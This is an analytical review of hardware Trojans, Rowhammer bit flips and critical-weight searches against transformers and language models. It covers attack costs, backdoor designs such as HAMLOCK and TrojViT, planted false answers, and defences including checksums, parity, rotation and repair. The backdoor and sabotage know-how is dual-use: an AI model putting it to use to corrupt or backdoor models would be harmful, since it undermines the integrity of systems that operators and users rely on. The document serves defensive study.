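Researchers have ruined transformers by changing a few weights in software or through memory faults, and the changes lasted until someone reloaded the model. A hardware Trojan has to make the same change from inside a chip. This is fairly easy with a small convolutional network, because the whole network can fit on the chip and the attacker can study both before manufacture. Large language models are too big to fit, and they mostly run on general-purpose chips designed before the models existed.

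### The cost of the search

Frman and colleagues give the complexity of SBWS, their group search, as $O(\log N \times G)$ for $N$ weights and $G$ starting groups. With 100 weights per group, $G = N/100$, and the search has to test every group once before it can rule any of them out. The number of groups to test therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, although going from 86 million weights to 7 billion raises $\log N$ by only about a quarter.

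| Network | Weights | Measurements in the first pass | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 600 | 10 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 86 million | 860,000 | 10 days |
| Language model | 7 billion | 70 million | 2.2 years |

The published timings don't show this growth because they come from very small networks. The group search took 65 seconds, a twelfth as long as the exhaustive search. If every measurement takes equally long, that ratio fits a network of about 1,200 weights, where the first pass needs only 12 measurements and halving the groups needs about 87. In a large model, the first pass takes nearly all the time.

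The same timings imply about two thirds of a second per measurement, but a language model can't be tested that quickly. A model with 7 billion weights does about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token. Testing it on 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each takes 1.4 quadrillion operations, or about nine seconds on an A100 processor running at half its peak speed. At that rate, the first pass would take 20 years on one A100, or about a week on a thousand of them. A government could afford that, but it would be a poor use of the money.

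Larger starting groups would reduce the number of measurements. When Frman and colleagues doubled the group size to 200, the search time fell from 65 to 50 seconds, but the average drop in accuracy shrank from 37.4 to 32.0 points. Their complexity formula stays logarithmic only if the number of groups is fixed. Dividing 7 billion weights into 1,000 groups would put 7 million in each. Altering that many at once might lower the model's accuracy whichever group was chosen, in which case the search could rule out almost none of them.

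Gradient scores remove the obstacle. Guo and colleagues used them to search a model with 14 billion weights in 18 minutes. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass, which is about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and the attacker then tests only a shortlist of weights. The derivative ranking that Grimsholm and colleagues used on LeNet-5 should therefore work on transformers with little change.

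Gradients do need more memory. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing them takes about 68 GB for Llama-3-8B: 16 for the weights, 32 for the gradients and 20 for the activations. For Llama-2-13B they estimate 108 GB. They call this a serious limit for attackers and say such demands often exceed the memory of a single high-end GPU, such as NVIDIA's B200. But a B200 has about 180 GB, enough for either example, and an attacker who can tamper with chip production can certainly rent one.

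### Catching one weight in a stream

Frman and colleagues assume that each weight they select sits in a particular register, a small storage cell on the chip. Their Trojan is attached to that register, so it needs no way to distinguish the weight from others. The assumption is reasonable for a very small network such as LeNet-5, which takes up 60 kilobytes at 8 bits per weight, because an accelerator can keep all of it on the chip.

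A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, about 280 times the 50 MB main cache of an H100, so its weights stay in external memory and pass through the chip in pieces. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) points out that an accelerator of this kind receives only excerpts of a model and has no information about the model's architecture. A Trojan in such an accelerator would have to detect when the weight it targets arrives.

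Many AI chips, including Google's TPUs, do their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of identical units that multiply and add. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, describe how one matrix streams through the grid by rows and the other by columns. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256, or 65,536 units. If a model with 7 billion weights ran on such a grid, each unit would handle about 107,000 different weights for every token the model writes. A Trojan that constantly corrupted one unit would therefore affect about 107,000 weights scattered across the model. This might ruin the model, but the attack would not depend on choosing a weight carefully.

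On a GPU, weights are even less tied to specific circuits. Software divides each matrix multiplication among thousands of arithmetic units, and the same weight can go to a different unit on the next run.

A Trojan cannot reliably identify a particular weight from any single piece of information the chip handles. The weight's memory address depends on where the software loaded the model, and the order in which weights arrive depends on how the software divided the matrices. The value alone is not enough, because an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, and about 27 million of the 7 billion weights would share each one on average. The Trojan would have to compare more of the surrounding data, which would take more circuitry and make the Trojan easier to find.

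Jin and colleagues describe a memory Trojan by Zhao and colleagues that needs no knowledge of a network's parameters. It uses changes in the ratio of reads to writes to detect where an inference starts and ends, then uses those boundaries to identify the input layer. This suits networks whose layers differ in size, as they do in most convolutional networks. A transformer's blocks are all alike, so their memory traffic is probably alike, and the ratio wouldn't distinguish one block from another.

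Streaming also limits how long a corrupted weight lasts, because each new fetch brings a correct copy from memory. For an answer of 500 tokens, the Trojan would have to alter the weight about 500 times to reproduce the permanent changes in the software experiments. Fewer alterations might do enough harm, because a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them, so an error in one step can affect later ones.

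Harming only one user is harder on a server, because servers usually process many requests together and fetch each weight once for the whole batch. If a secret phrase in one prompt triggered the Trojan during a batch of 32 requests, the server would use the altered weight to compute all 32 answers.

The survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) separates attackers who can reach only the external memory and the data bus from those who can attack structures on the chip or insert Trojans. A large transformer is more exposed to the first group than a small convolutional network because its weights cross the bus repeatedly, while the small network's may cross it only once, at start-up.

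### Chips that are older than their models

Under the SBWS threat model, the attacker knows the whole network, including every weight, before the chip ships. This is realistic if a company orders a chip for one finished network. Warnecke and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic for accelerators such as Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine, which are designed independently of the models they will run. The model usually doesn't exist yet when the chip goes into production, and a different company often develops it.

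Even if the attacker guesses the right model, its weights may have different values or positions by the time it reaches the chip. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) shifts many weights slightly, which defeats a circuit that compares exact values. Quantization replaces the stored numbers, and one operator may use 8 bits per weight while another uses 4. Operators also have to divide the matrices of large models among several cards. For example, a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 140 GB and won't fit on one 80 GB card. A weight's position within its card's share then depends on how many cards there are.

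Fixed-function chips are an exception to nearly all of this. FINN, the software that *FINN-Tro* attacks, turns one trained network into a circuit with separate hardware for each layer. A transformer built this way would have weights that are known in advance and could be stored in fixed locations. Size limits this approach, because even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 3.5 GB, about 70 times the H100's cache.

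Small vision transformers are a much better fit. ViT-Tiny has about 6 million weights, or 6 MB at 8 bits each, and Galil and colleagues removed 99.7% of its accuracy with a single sign flip. The first pass of SBWS would take about 60,000 measurements, or 17 hours at one second each. On a dedicated chip in a camera or a medical device, such a model would meet every condition that makes small convolutional networks vulnerable, and its attention layers wouldn't protect it.

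Open-weight models are a partial exception, because an attacker can download and study them, and many organizations run fine-tuned versions of the same few models. *Invisible Hands* tests whether critical weights stay in the same positions after fine-tuning. Almalky and colleagues assume that the victim (a hospital, in their example) keeps its weights and data secret but uses a publicly known architecture. The attacker searches a public model with that architecture for bits to flip, then uses a memory fault to flip the bits at the same positions in the victim's model.

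The search first finds the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, which is the second layer in Llama-2-7B. It then ranks each weight in that layer by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. This score is close to the product $wx$ that explains super weights, and computing it requires no gradients. Almalky and colleagues tried the attack on six language models with 7 to 13 billion weights, quantized to 8 and 4 bits. They report that the same sequence of positions worked across tasks and data sets.

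The claim that the attacker needs to know only the architecture is probably too broad. A fine-tuned model inherits nearly all its weights from the public model, so its weak points are unsurprisingly in the same places. A model trained from scratch need not share them. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base, with the same architecture, had their outliers in different positions. The evidence therefore supports attacks on models fine-tuned from a known model, rather than on every model with the same architecture.

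This would still help a Trojan's designer, who could choose positions in a popular open-weight model and expect them to stay critical in many fine-tuned versions. But the model family would have to remain popular while the chip is designed, manufactured and sold, and a developer who trains the next version from scratch may unknowingly move the critical weights. CoarseHammer requires even less knowledge because it targets whole tensors found in most models of a given type. A Trojan with the same targets would not depend on the exact copy of the model, but it would still have to identify those tensors in the stream.

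### Choosing the target after delivery

Warnecke and colleagues avoid having to predict which model a chip will run by leaving the Trojan unprogrammed at first. The chip leaves the factory with a circuit that can replace selected parameters but contains no list of them. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains the victim's model, works out a backdoor that changes as few parameters as possible, and loads the replacements into the Trojan. The chip then substitutes them whenever it runs that model, and the Trojan does nothing when the chip runs any other model.

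They built this into a commercial accelerator, AMD Xilinx's Vitis AI DPU, and attacked a network that recognizes traffic signs. The Trojan replaced 30 parameters, which made the network read stop signs as right-of-way signs when the image contained a pattern covering 6.25% of its area. The model outside the chip was unchanged. Those 30 parameters are 0.069% of the total, so the network has only about 43,000 parameters.

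A Trojan against a transformer might not need to make more replacements than one against the sign recognizer. One to three flips have been enough to ruin some language models, and Guo and colleagues planted false answers with 3 to 14 flips. Detecting the right moment to make the replacements would be harder, because a model with 7 billion weights would send about 160,000 times as many parameters past the Trojan as the sign recognizer does, and data that occurs only once in the small network could occur many times in the large one.

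The attacker must also compromise both the supply chain and the deployed device. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach a car's computer during a routine inspection, by breaking into the car, or over a network. An attacker with that much access could change the model file instead, but a Trojan leaves the file intact, so checking it reveals nothing and reloading it doesn't repair the damage. The attacker can also put the same dormant circuit into every car and activate it in only a few. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could carry out this attack, and it seems unlikely that anyone else could.

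### Trojans that don't alter weights

*HAMLOCK* reduces what the circuit has to detect. The attacker first adjusts the model so that up to three neurons respond unusually strongly when a picture contains a secret mark. One circuit monitors those neurons, and a second changes the network's final scores when the neurons respond strongly. On a chip without these circuits, the altered model classifies even marked pictures correctly. The attack worked on every marked picture from three image collections.

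The attacker needs full access to the model, and both circuits must be connected to the right signals. This is feasible on the custom chips for small devices that *HAMLOCK* considers, but its threat model excludes GPUs and ordinary processors. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* points out that the same kinds of custom chip now run language models. This gives an attacker an opportunity, but it doesn't show that three neurons would still be a reliable signal in a transformer, or after someone else fine-tunes or quantizes the model.

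*FINN-Tro*, which changes the scores in the last layer, needs no access to the trained model. Its most damaging version raised the score of one class so much that the network always chose that class. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, from 93.0% to 10.1% on handwritten digits and from 84.2% to 10.0% on small colour pictures.

When the Trojan acted on every fifth picture, the digit network scored 76.2%, almost exactly what we would expect if it worked normally on four fifths of the pictures and guessed on the rest. The same schedule would do more damage to a language model, which runs once per token. Every answer of five or more tokens would contain at least one corrupted step, and the model would have to continue from it.

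The attack depends on the last layer having its own hardware, as in a circuit generated by FINN. On a shared accelerator, the Trojan would have to detect when the last layer is running. That should be easier than detecting one weight, but it is the same kind of problem. The effect would also be easier to notice, because the language model would output the same token over and over.

Heidary and Joardar's Trojan doesn't require the attacker to choose weights, layers or models. The attacker, a dishonest foundry or a supplier of design blocks, swaps the input connections of some adders inside the chip's multipliers. Addition gives the same result in any order, so a new chip passes its tests. But the swap puts certain transistors under voltage more of the time, so they slow down sooner. After some years, part of the multiplier no longer finishes in time and begins to give wrong results. In a simulation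 of an 8-bit multiplier with every adder rewired, 16% of all input combinations could produce errors after four years.

This is an ageing attack rather than a Trojan in the usual sense, because it has no trigger. It would affect any model run on the chip, including ones that didn't exist when the foundry made it. But the attacker can't choose when the harm begins. Chips allow some spare time for each operation to account for normal ageing, so in the simulations accuracy hardly changed during the first years.

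It is also one of the few circuit manipulations with a published result for a transformer. Heidary and Joardar report average accuracy losses after four years of 51% for convolutional networks, 26% for a graph network that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for BERT on film reviews. The convolutional networks lost almost four times as much accuracy as BERT, but BERT had less to lose because its task has only two answers. If the losses are percentage points and BERT started at about 93%, it lost about a third of the 43 points that separated it from guessing. A convolutional network that starts at 90% on a ten-class task and loses 51 points loses nearly two thirds of its 80-point margin over guessing.

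That makes BERT about twice as robust, though the comparison is between one transformer and several convolutional networks on different tasks. Unlike the errors in the weight attacks, these errors are spread over a large share of all multiplications and affect only the mantissa, so no product becomes enormous. BERT's result fits the earlier evidence that transformers tolerate many moderate errors well, but it provides little evidence about how they handle a single damaging change to a critical weight.

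| Attack | What the attacker changes | Tested on | Knowledge of the model | Extra circuitry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Parameters on their way into the chip | Traffic-sign network | Complete, after delivery | 0.24% |
| *HAMLOCK* | A few neurons and the final scores | Image classifiers | Complete, before manufacture | As little as 0.01% |
| *FINN-Tro* | Final scores | Digit network and a 12-layer convolutional network | None | Up to 6.7% more logic cells |
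| Heidary and Joardar | Wiring of the multipliers | Convolutional and graph networks, BERT (simulated) | None | None |

The attacks that need no knowledge of the model can't target particular weights. They can't use sensitivity scores, so they are equally dangerous whether or not SBWS works on transformers.

### Memory faults on GPUs

An attacker who uses Rowhammer avoids most of the Trojan's difficulties, because every later computation uses the corrupted copy of the weight in memory. No circuit has to intercept the weight in a data stream or act again for each token. However, the attacker cannot freely choose which bits to flip.

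Warnecke and colleagues considered Rowhammer unreliable and cited work in which one bit flip could take days. That argument is considerably weaker for graphics cards, because the GPUThor experiments flipped between one bit in 111,000 and one in 21,000.

At these rates, any particular bit is still very unlikely to be in a weak cell. If a model has 50 bits that would each ruin it, the chance that at least one of them is in a weak cell is at most about 0.2%. An attacker who relies on a precise sensitivity ranking would therefore need to control where the victim's data is stored.

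A less selective attack has better odds. Llama-3.2-3B has about 175,000 normalization weights, or 5.6 million bits in FP32. If weak cells were spread evenly, between 50 and 260 of them would hold one of those bits. This estimate is rough because weak cells aren't spread evenly and an attacker may not be able to reach them all. In software, CoarseHammer's median successful attack took 24 flips on the most resistant of its four language models. Neither the GPUHammer nor the GPUThor experiments tested such an attack on a language model.

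A Trojan is therefore better suited to a chip made for one small network, where the target is fixed and the weights may be kept out of external memory, where Rowhammer would reach them. Rowhammer is better suited to a large language model on a workstation card, because the weights stay in memory for hours or days and almost nothing is fixed enough for a Trojan to target.

### The search for a working example

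As of late 2026, web searches turn up no detailed account of a Trojan working on a transformer accelerator. The nearest candidate is the *IEEE Micro* article by Dharavath and colleagues. *FINN-Tro* reports in one sentence that this attack and a related one caused severe accuracy losses with very low hardware overhead, but doesn't specify which transformer was used, how large it was or whether the attack chose particular weights. If the experiment used a small model on a dedicated chip, it would confirm that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent such an attack, but the problem of streaming weights would remain open.

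*TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) uses "Trojan" to mean a set of bits that the attacker flips in a vision transformer's weights in DRAM. The attack involves no malicious circuit, so the word can make the paper look like stronger evidence about hardware Trojans than it is. The paper also reports that backdoors designed for convolutional networks worked poorly when applied directly to vision transformers, with low success rates and low accuracy on normal images. Its own attack uses a trigger made of image patches and takes attention into account. An attacker adapting a backdoor from a convolutional network to a transformer may therefore have to redesign the method as well as the circuit.

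*HAMLOCK* refers to documented backdoors in other kinds of chip, including military-grade FPGAs, but acknowledges that such attacks have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators.

A direct test would not be very difficult, because Grimsholm and colleagues already have a derivative-based ranking and Trojans that work on an FPGA. Replacing LeNet-5 with a vision transformer small enough to stay on the chip would show whether the ranking and the Trojans still work together in a network with attention. A second version that kept the weights in external memory would test the harder requirement, and its result would matter much more for language models.

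## Which protections carry over to transformers?

A defence can act on the weights in memory, the path from memory to the multiplier, the matrix multiplication, or the model's output. A check's position matters more than the architecture it protects, because a check can only detect changes that happened before it. A bit flipped in memory stays wrong through every later step, so later checks can still detect it. A memory check would miss a Trojan that alters a weight after the chip has read it, because the stored copy is still correct.

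| Where the check acts | Flipped bit in memory | Trojan that alters a weight after it leaves memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Detects it | Misses it |
| Path to the multiplier | Detects it | Detects it only if the Trojan acts before the check |
| Matrix product | Detects it if the expected total comes from clean weights | The same |
| Output | Detects it if the test inputs reveal the damage | Detects it only if the Trojan is active during the test |

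The entries in the last column are inferences, because the defences described here were tested on memory or arithmetic faults, not on hardware Trojans.

### Error-correcting memory and hashes

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. On each read, the memory controller recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit is wrong, the differences identify it and the controller flips it back. If two are wrong, the controller detects the error but cannot locate it. Three or more wrong bits can go undetected or cause the controller to flip the wrong bit.

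The error-correcting code works the same way whatever the bits represent, so it carries over to transformers unchanged. It also covers the biases and normalization weights that CoarseHammer attacks. But the code has more places to fail in a larger model. On the worst card in the GPUThor experiments, about one bit in 21,000 flipped. If these weak bits were spread at random, an 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B would have about 2,300 words of memory with two weak bits and about three words with three. ResNet-50 would have about 19 words with two and probably none with three. Clustering would raise these numbers, and GPUThor did get past error correction on one card.

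A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. An operator can hash the weights when loading the model and repeat this at intervals. Hashing detects any number of flips in any tensor but doesn't repair them, and the model can give wrong answers until the next check. Checking a model with 7 billion weights means reading all 14 GB, about as much memory traffic as generating one token, so checking at every step would roughly double the memory traffic and is impractical. An attacker who knows the schedule could time the flips to fall between two checks.

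Neither error correction nor hashing the stored weights detects a Trojan near the multiplier. Suppose memory holds a weight of 0.8. The controller reads it, finds the check bits correct and passes it on. The Trojan then changes the copy in the chip's register to −0.8, which the multiplier uses. A program that hashes the memory still reads 0.8 and reports that the model is intact. Error correction would help only if the Trojan altered the data before the controller checked it and left the check bits unchanged.

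### Protecting only the critical bits

Galil and colleagues propose extra protection for the sign bits that their own attack would target. The defender can store several copies of each bit and take a majority vote, or apply an error-correcting code to those bits alone. They tested this defense against the gradient search by Rakin and colleagues, with one to ten bit flips. The table shows the average share of accuracy that the attack removed.

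| Network | Type | No protection | 0.001% of weights protected | 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 88.9% | 58.8% (100 weights) | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 93.9% | 39.1% (250 weights) | 1.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Convolutional | 99.9% | 99.8% (30 weights) | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 82.3% | 40.5% (900 weights) | 0.2% |

Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% nullifies the attack on every model they tried, which is wrong for MobileNet-V2.

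The vision transformer needed no larger a share of its weights protected than the ResNets did. For a similar result, it needed about three and a half times as many protected weights as ResNet-50, roughly in proportion to the models' sizes. This evidence comes from only one transformer, though. The gradient search also damages it far less than choosing weights by magnitude does, so the protection might be less effective against a stronger attack.

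In a language model with 7 billion weights, storing two extra copies of the sign bits for 1% of the weights (70 million) would take only 17.5 MB. Choosing which sign bits to protect is much harder, because a score that works for one language model can fail for another. Sign-bit protection also leaves the exponent bits exposed. In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit of almost any weight is dangerous, so a defender would have to protect one bit in sixteen across the whole model.

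Galil and colleagues don't say whether the attacker in this test knew which bits they had protected. An attacker who knew would look for the next most harmful bits. A language model may have many of these, since excluding one vulnerable matrix didn't stop the search by Guo and colleagues.

Galil and colleagues defeated two other defences for stored weights. One multiplies every weight by a constant before storing it and divides by the same constant before use, which shrinks small additive errors. It does not protect against sign flips. If the constant is 10, a weight of 0.8 is stored as 8, a sign flip changes it to −8, and dividing by 10 gives −0.8. The other, DeepNcode, stores each weight as a longer codeword and corrects small errors by choosing the nearest valid codeword. An attacker who can observe the decoded values can search for flips that lead to a valid codeword for a weight of the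 opposite sign.

### A parity bit that travels with the weight

A check closer to the multiplier needs redundancy that stays with the weight. Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, store this redundancy in the weight itself. They set the lowest mantissa bit of each FP32 weight so that its 32 bits contain an even number of ones. This barely changes the weight. If any single bit flips later, the count becomes odd, and the system replaces the weight with zero. This usually does little harm because most weights in a vision transformer are already close to zero.

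Baradaran and colleagues tested three sizes each of ViT, DeiT and Swin on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using random bit flips. The protected models stayed reliable up to about one flipped bit in 100,000. The researchers report up to a thousandfold improvement, but it was nearer a hundredfold for DeiT-Tiny, the model whose results they show in most detail. They excluded flips of the top exponent bit because these often produce infinities or NaN. Parity would detect these flips too, so excluding them probably understates the benefit.

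The method adds no memory, but an attacker who knows about it can defeat it by flipping two bits in the same weight, because the number of ones stays even. Baradaran and colleagues did not test it against an attacker, and they leave quantized models to future work. In an 8-bit weight, the lowest bit represents a full quantization step, so giving it up loses some precision.

Replacing a faulty weight with zero is riskier in a language model. Zeroing one super weight destroyed Mistral-7B. With this defence in place, flipping even the least significant bit of that weight would have the same result, because the defence would then zero the weight. A language model would need a stored backup of such weights instead.

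Parity could also detect some Trojans if the chip checked it immediately before multiplying. A sign flip changes one bit, so the check would catch it. But a Trojan could instead set weights to zero, which is one of the two alterations that Frman and colleagues propose. A zero weight has an even number of ones, namely none, so it would always pass the check.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of matrix products, and there is a cheap way to check one without repeating it. Let each row of $X$ hold the inputs for one token, and let $W$ hold the weights:

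$$XW = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&9\\6&7\end{pmatrix}$$

The four outputs add up to 24. The same total follows from sums of the inputs and weights. The columns of $X$ add up to 4 and 3, the rows of $W$ add up to 3 and 4, and $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 = 24$.

Now suppose a fault changes the weight 4 to −4. The outputs become 2, −7, 6 and −1, which add up to 0. If the defender computed the row sums of $W$ from clean weights before deployment, the expected total is still 24, so the check detects the fault. If the chip computes the row sums from the weights it has just fetched, it gets 3 and −4. The expected total is then $4 \times 3 + 3 \times (-4) = 0$, which matches the actual total. The check misses the faulty weight because it tests only whether the chip multiplied correctly.

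A checksum with precomputed sums can detect both a memory fault and a Trojan that alters a weight on its way to the multiplier. If the chip instead computes the sums as it runs, the check misses memory faults and any Trojan that alters a weight before the chip uses it for both the sum and the product. A Trojan designer who knew about the check could also attack the comparison or alter the result after it.

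The check can also occasionally miss an error. The total changes by the error in the weight times the sum of the inputs it multiplies, here $-8 \times 3 = -24$. If the two tokens' inputs were 2 and −2, they would sum to zero and the total would not change, although both outputs would be wrong. Different inputs would probably reveal the error soon afterwards.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023) built such a check for vision transformers in *ALBERTA*. They note that storing the weight sums before deployment saves computation. The check must also use sums stored beforehand to detect altered weights.

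The two checksum totals can't be expected to match exactly, because floating-point rounding makes them differ slightly even without a fault. Liu and colleagues ran clean images through each layer, recorded the differences and set a limit that rounding alone would almost never exceed. The checksums worked best in 64-bit precision, even though the models ran in 16-bit. In DeiT-base, the method detected all but 31 of 3,890 injected errors that changed the predicted class.

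The check added less than 0.2% to the computation. Running the most vulnerable layers twice would have added about 40% and provided only 90% coverage. When a check fails, the system reruns the layer, which fixes a temporary error in the arithmetic. A flipped bit in memory would cause the same failure again, so an operator would have to reload the weights.

The two sources on vision transformers disagree about the memory overhead of *ALBERTA*. Liu and colleagues report less than 0.01%, while Baradaran and colleagues report 25%. Protecting every weight matrix in DeiT-base's blocks requires storing one sum for each input to each matrix, and these sums number about 0.08% as many as the weights. Liu and colleagues protect only the layers that matter most, which may explain their lower figure, but nothing in the design explains the 25% figure.

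These results come from random errors in layer outputs. Liu and colleagues didn't alter weights or test an attack. They excluded errors outside a layer's normal range, assuming other methods would stop those. They also left out the two matrix products inside attention, between queries and keys and between attention probabilities and values. This omission matters little for weight attacks because neither product contains stored weights.

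Normalization weights are a bigger gap in checksum protection because they aren't part of a matrix product. CoarseHammer targets biases in convolutional networks, and a defender can include the sum of a layer's clean biases in its checksum. In language models, it targets normalization weights, which need a separate check. This is one of the few cases where the architecture makes a protection carry over less well. Range clipping, another check on the computation, had already failed against CoarseHammer on convolutional networks.

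### Forget and Rewire

A defender can also make individual weights matter less, so that altering one does little harm even if undetected. *Forget and Rewire*, which Nazari, Makrani and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2024, does this for transformers. As Karamat and colleagues describe it, the method uses gradients to find weights that contribute almost nothing, removes them, and splits important weights across the freed places. If a weight of 0.8 becomes two halves of 0.4, flipping the sign of one half changes the product half as much as flipping the original weight would. The method lowers the undamaged model's performance by at most 2%.

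*Rotated Robustness* retested *Forget and Rewire* on eight language models with 125 million to about 14 billion weights. Without protection, the gradient search needed 2 to 18 bit flips to push perplexity above 100. With *Forget and Rewire*, the search needed more flips for six of the models, but 46 were enough for all eight. An attacker who knew the rewiring could reproduce a known single-bit failure with one to six flips.

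The defence also added between 51% and 221% to the time needed to generate each token. The retest may be unfair to the original method, since it comes from researchers promoting a competing defence. Nazari and colleagues evaluated their method on much smaller transformers and wrote that large models would need further optimization.

### Why rotation protects against outliers

The competing defence starts from the random-fault scan on OPT-125M. Each trial flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits, or roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity, normally about 25, ended above 100 in 26 of the 500 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. The model tolerated the faults in most trials.

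The researchers traced some of the failures to single faulty bits in weights that multiplied one particular input. That input reached a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. They found the same pattern in larger models. In Llama-2-7B, flipping one bit in a weight that multiplied its layer's largest input raised perplexity from 5.2 to about 21,800.

The failure rate also gives a rough count of such bits. If one bit was enough in every failed trial, OPT-125M has about 180 critical bits among its 680 million. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials, gives about 115 among 52 billion, so the larger model would not have more of them. These bits are few enough to protect individually, if a defender could find every one, but the counts exclude bits that do harm only in combination.

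*Rotated Robustness* spreads each large input over many coordinates. It multiplies the inputs $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and multiplies the weights by its transpose. The output stays the same:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

With inputs 10 and 0 and weights 0.5 and 0.2, the output is 5. The simplest mixing step replaces two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Applied to both pairs, it changes the inputs to 7.07 and 7.07 and the weights to 0.495 and 0.212, and the output is still 5. But an error of 1 in the first weight now changes the output by 7.07 instead of 10. If the input of 10 is spread over 4,096 coordinates, it contributes only 0.16 to each, and the same error changes the output by about one sixty-fourth as much as it would without mixing. The method mixes large inputs most thoroughly and small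 ones less, which saves computation.

The defender rotates the weights once, before quantizing them, and the model rotates its inputs as it runs. No retraining is needed. The comparison also included RADAR and QuaRot. RADAR, a 2021 defence, stores a two-bit signature for each group of weights and zeroes any group whose signature changes. QuaRot is a rotation designed to improve quantization rather than security.

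| Defence | Flips until perplexity exceeded 100 (eight models) | Bits needed to recreate a known single-bit failure | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–18 | 1 | – |
| *Forget and Rewire* | 46 or fewer | 1–6 | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR | 100 or fewer | 2 | −1% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40, 43, 80, and over 100 in five models | 2,714–12,341 | 4% to 15% |
| *Rotated Robustness* | 79, 99, and over 100 in six models | 1,906–12,197 | 0.5% to 10% |

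Rotation clearly works better here than the other approaches. Much of the benefit seems to come from rotation itself, since QuaRot did about as well on the five largest models and needed at least as many bits in the recreation test. An operator who rotates a model to quantize it may therefore already have much of this protection. The new method does better than QuaRot on smaller models and slows prompt processing less, adding 5% to 14% to the time compared with QuaRot's 14% to 68%.

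The tests included informed attackers, but only to a limited extent. In the flip counts, the attacker had the rotated weights and their gradients and ran a new search on each protected model. In the recreation test, the attacker knew the whole defence, but the researchers measured only how many bits it takes to reproduce one old failure. They acknowledge that a different attack might need fewer. They didn't test SBFA, a newer search that often needs only one flip.

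The defence covers only the 8-bit weights in the large matrices. It leaves the normalization weights as they are because they scale each coordinate separately, and mixing the coordinates would change their effect. An attacker can still flip bits in these weights, in the embeddings, or in the stored quantization scale factors. CoarseHammer would therefore bypass this defence on a language model.

Unlike error correction, rotation should help wherever a weight is altered, because a weight altered in a register multiplies the same spread-out inputs as one altered in memory. If the defender chooses the rotation after the chip ships, it also changes the stored values a Trojan might have been built to recognize. Rotation is the most promising of these defences against Trojans in transformers, and a simulated Trojan would be an easy first test.

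### Checking the output and repairing the model

Checks on the output need no access to the chip's internals. LM-Fix, a 2025 method for language models, feeds a fixed test input through the model and compares the last layer's result with a stored reference. Karamat and colleagues object that one fixed input may leave some weights unused and that an informed attacker could choose bit flips that barely change the result. If a Trojan's trigger depends on the input, repeating the same test is also no more likely to activate it than running the test once. Varied tests have a better chance, but they can still miss a rare trigger.

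Once a check has found damage, the simplest repair is to reload the weights. *BitFlipScope*, by Karamat and colleagues, is meant for cases where reloading is slow or no clean copy exists. Without a clean copy, it multiplies each transformer block's contribution to the running sum by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures the loss. Raising the factor for a damaged block increases the loss sharply and lowering it reduces the loss, while changing the factor for a healthy block has little effect. The method then removes the damaged block's contribution.

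| Model | Accuracy on MMLU before | After one flip | After removing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

The repaired models are usable but clearly worse than the originals. The repair depends on residual connections, which let the running sum bypass the missing block. ResNets also have residual connections, but in a network without them, such as VGG16, removing a layer would cut off the later layers from their input. Finding the block in a 32-block model takes 256 passes over the test questions, or 64 if fewer factors are tried.

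When a clean copy of the model is available, *BitFlipScope* compares its internal values with those of the damaged model block by block, narrows the search to a few tensors and restores the damaged one. The repair recovered full accuracy in every test. Karamat and colleagues count about a hundred times fewer comparisons than checking every weight would take. But their method has to run the clean model, which requires holding all the clean weights in memory, so overwriting the damaged model with that copy would often be simpler.

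Karamat and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the method. Such an attacker could plant a false answer to one question, which would hardly change the loss on the questions used for diagnosis. Restoring the weights achieves nothing against a Trojan in the chip. Removing the affected block could help, but only if the Trojan is active while the operator is looking for it.
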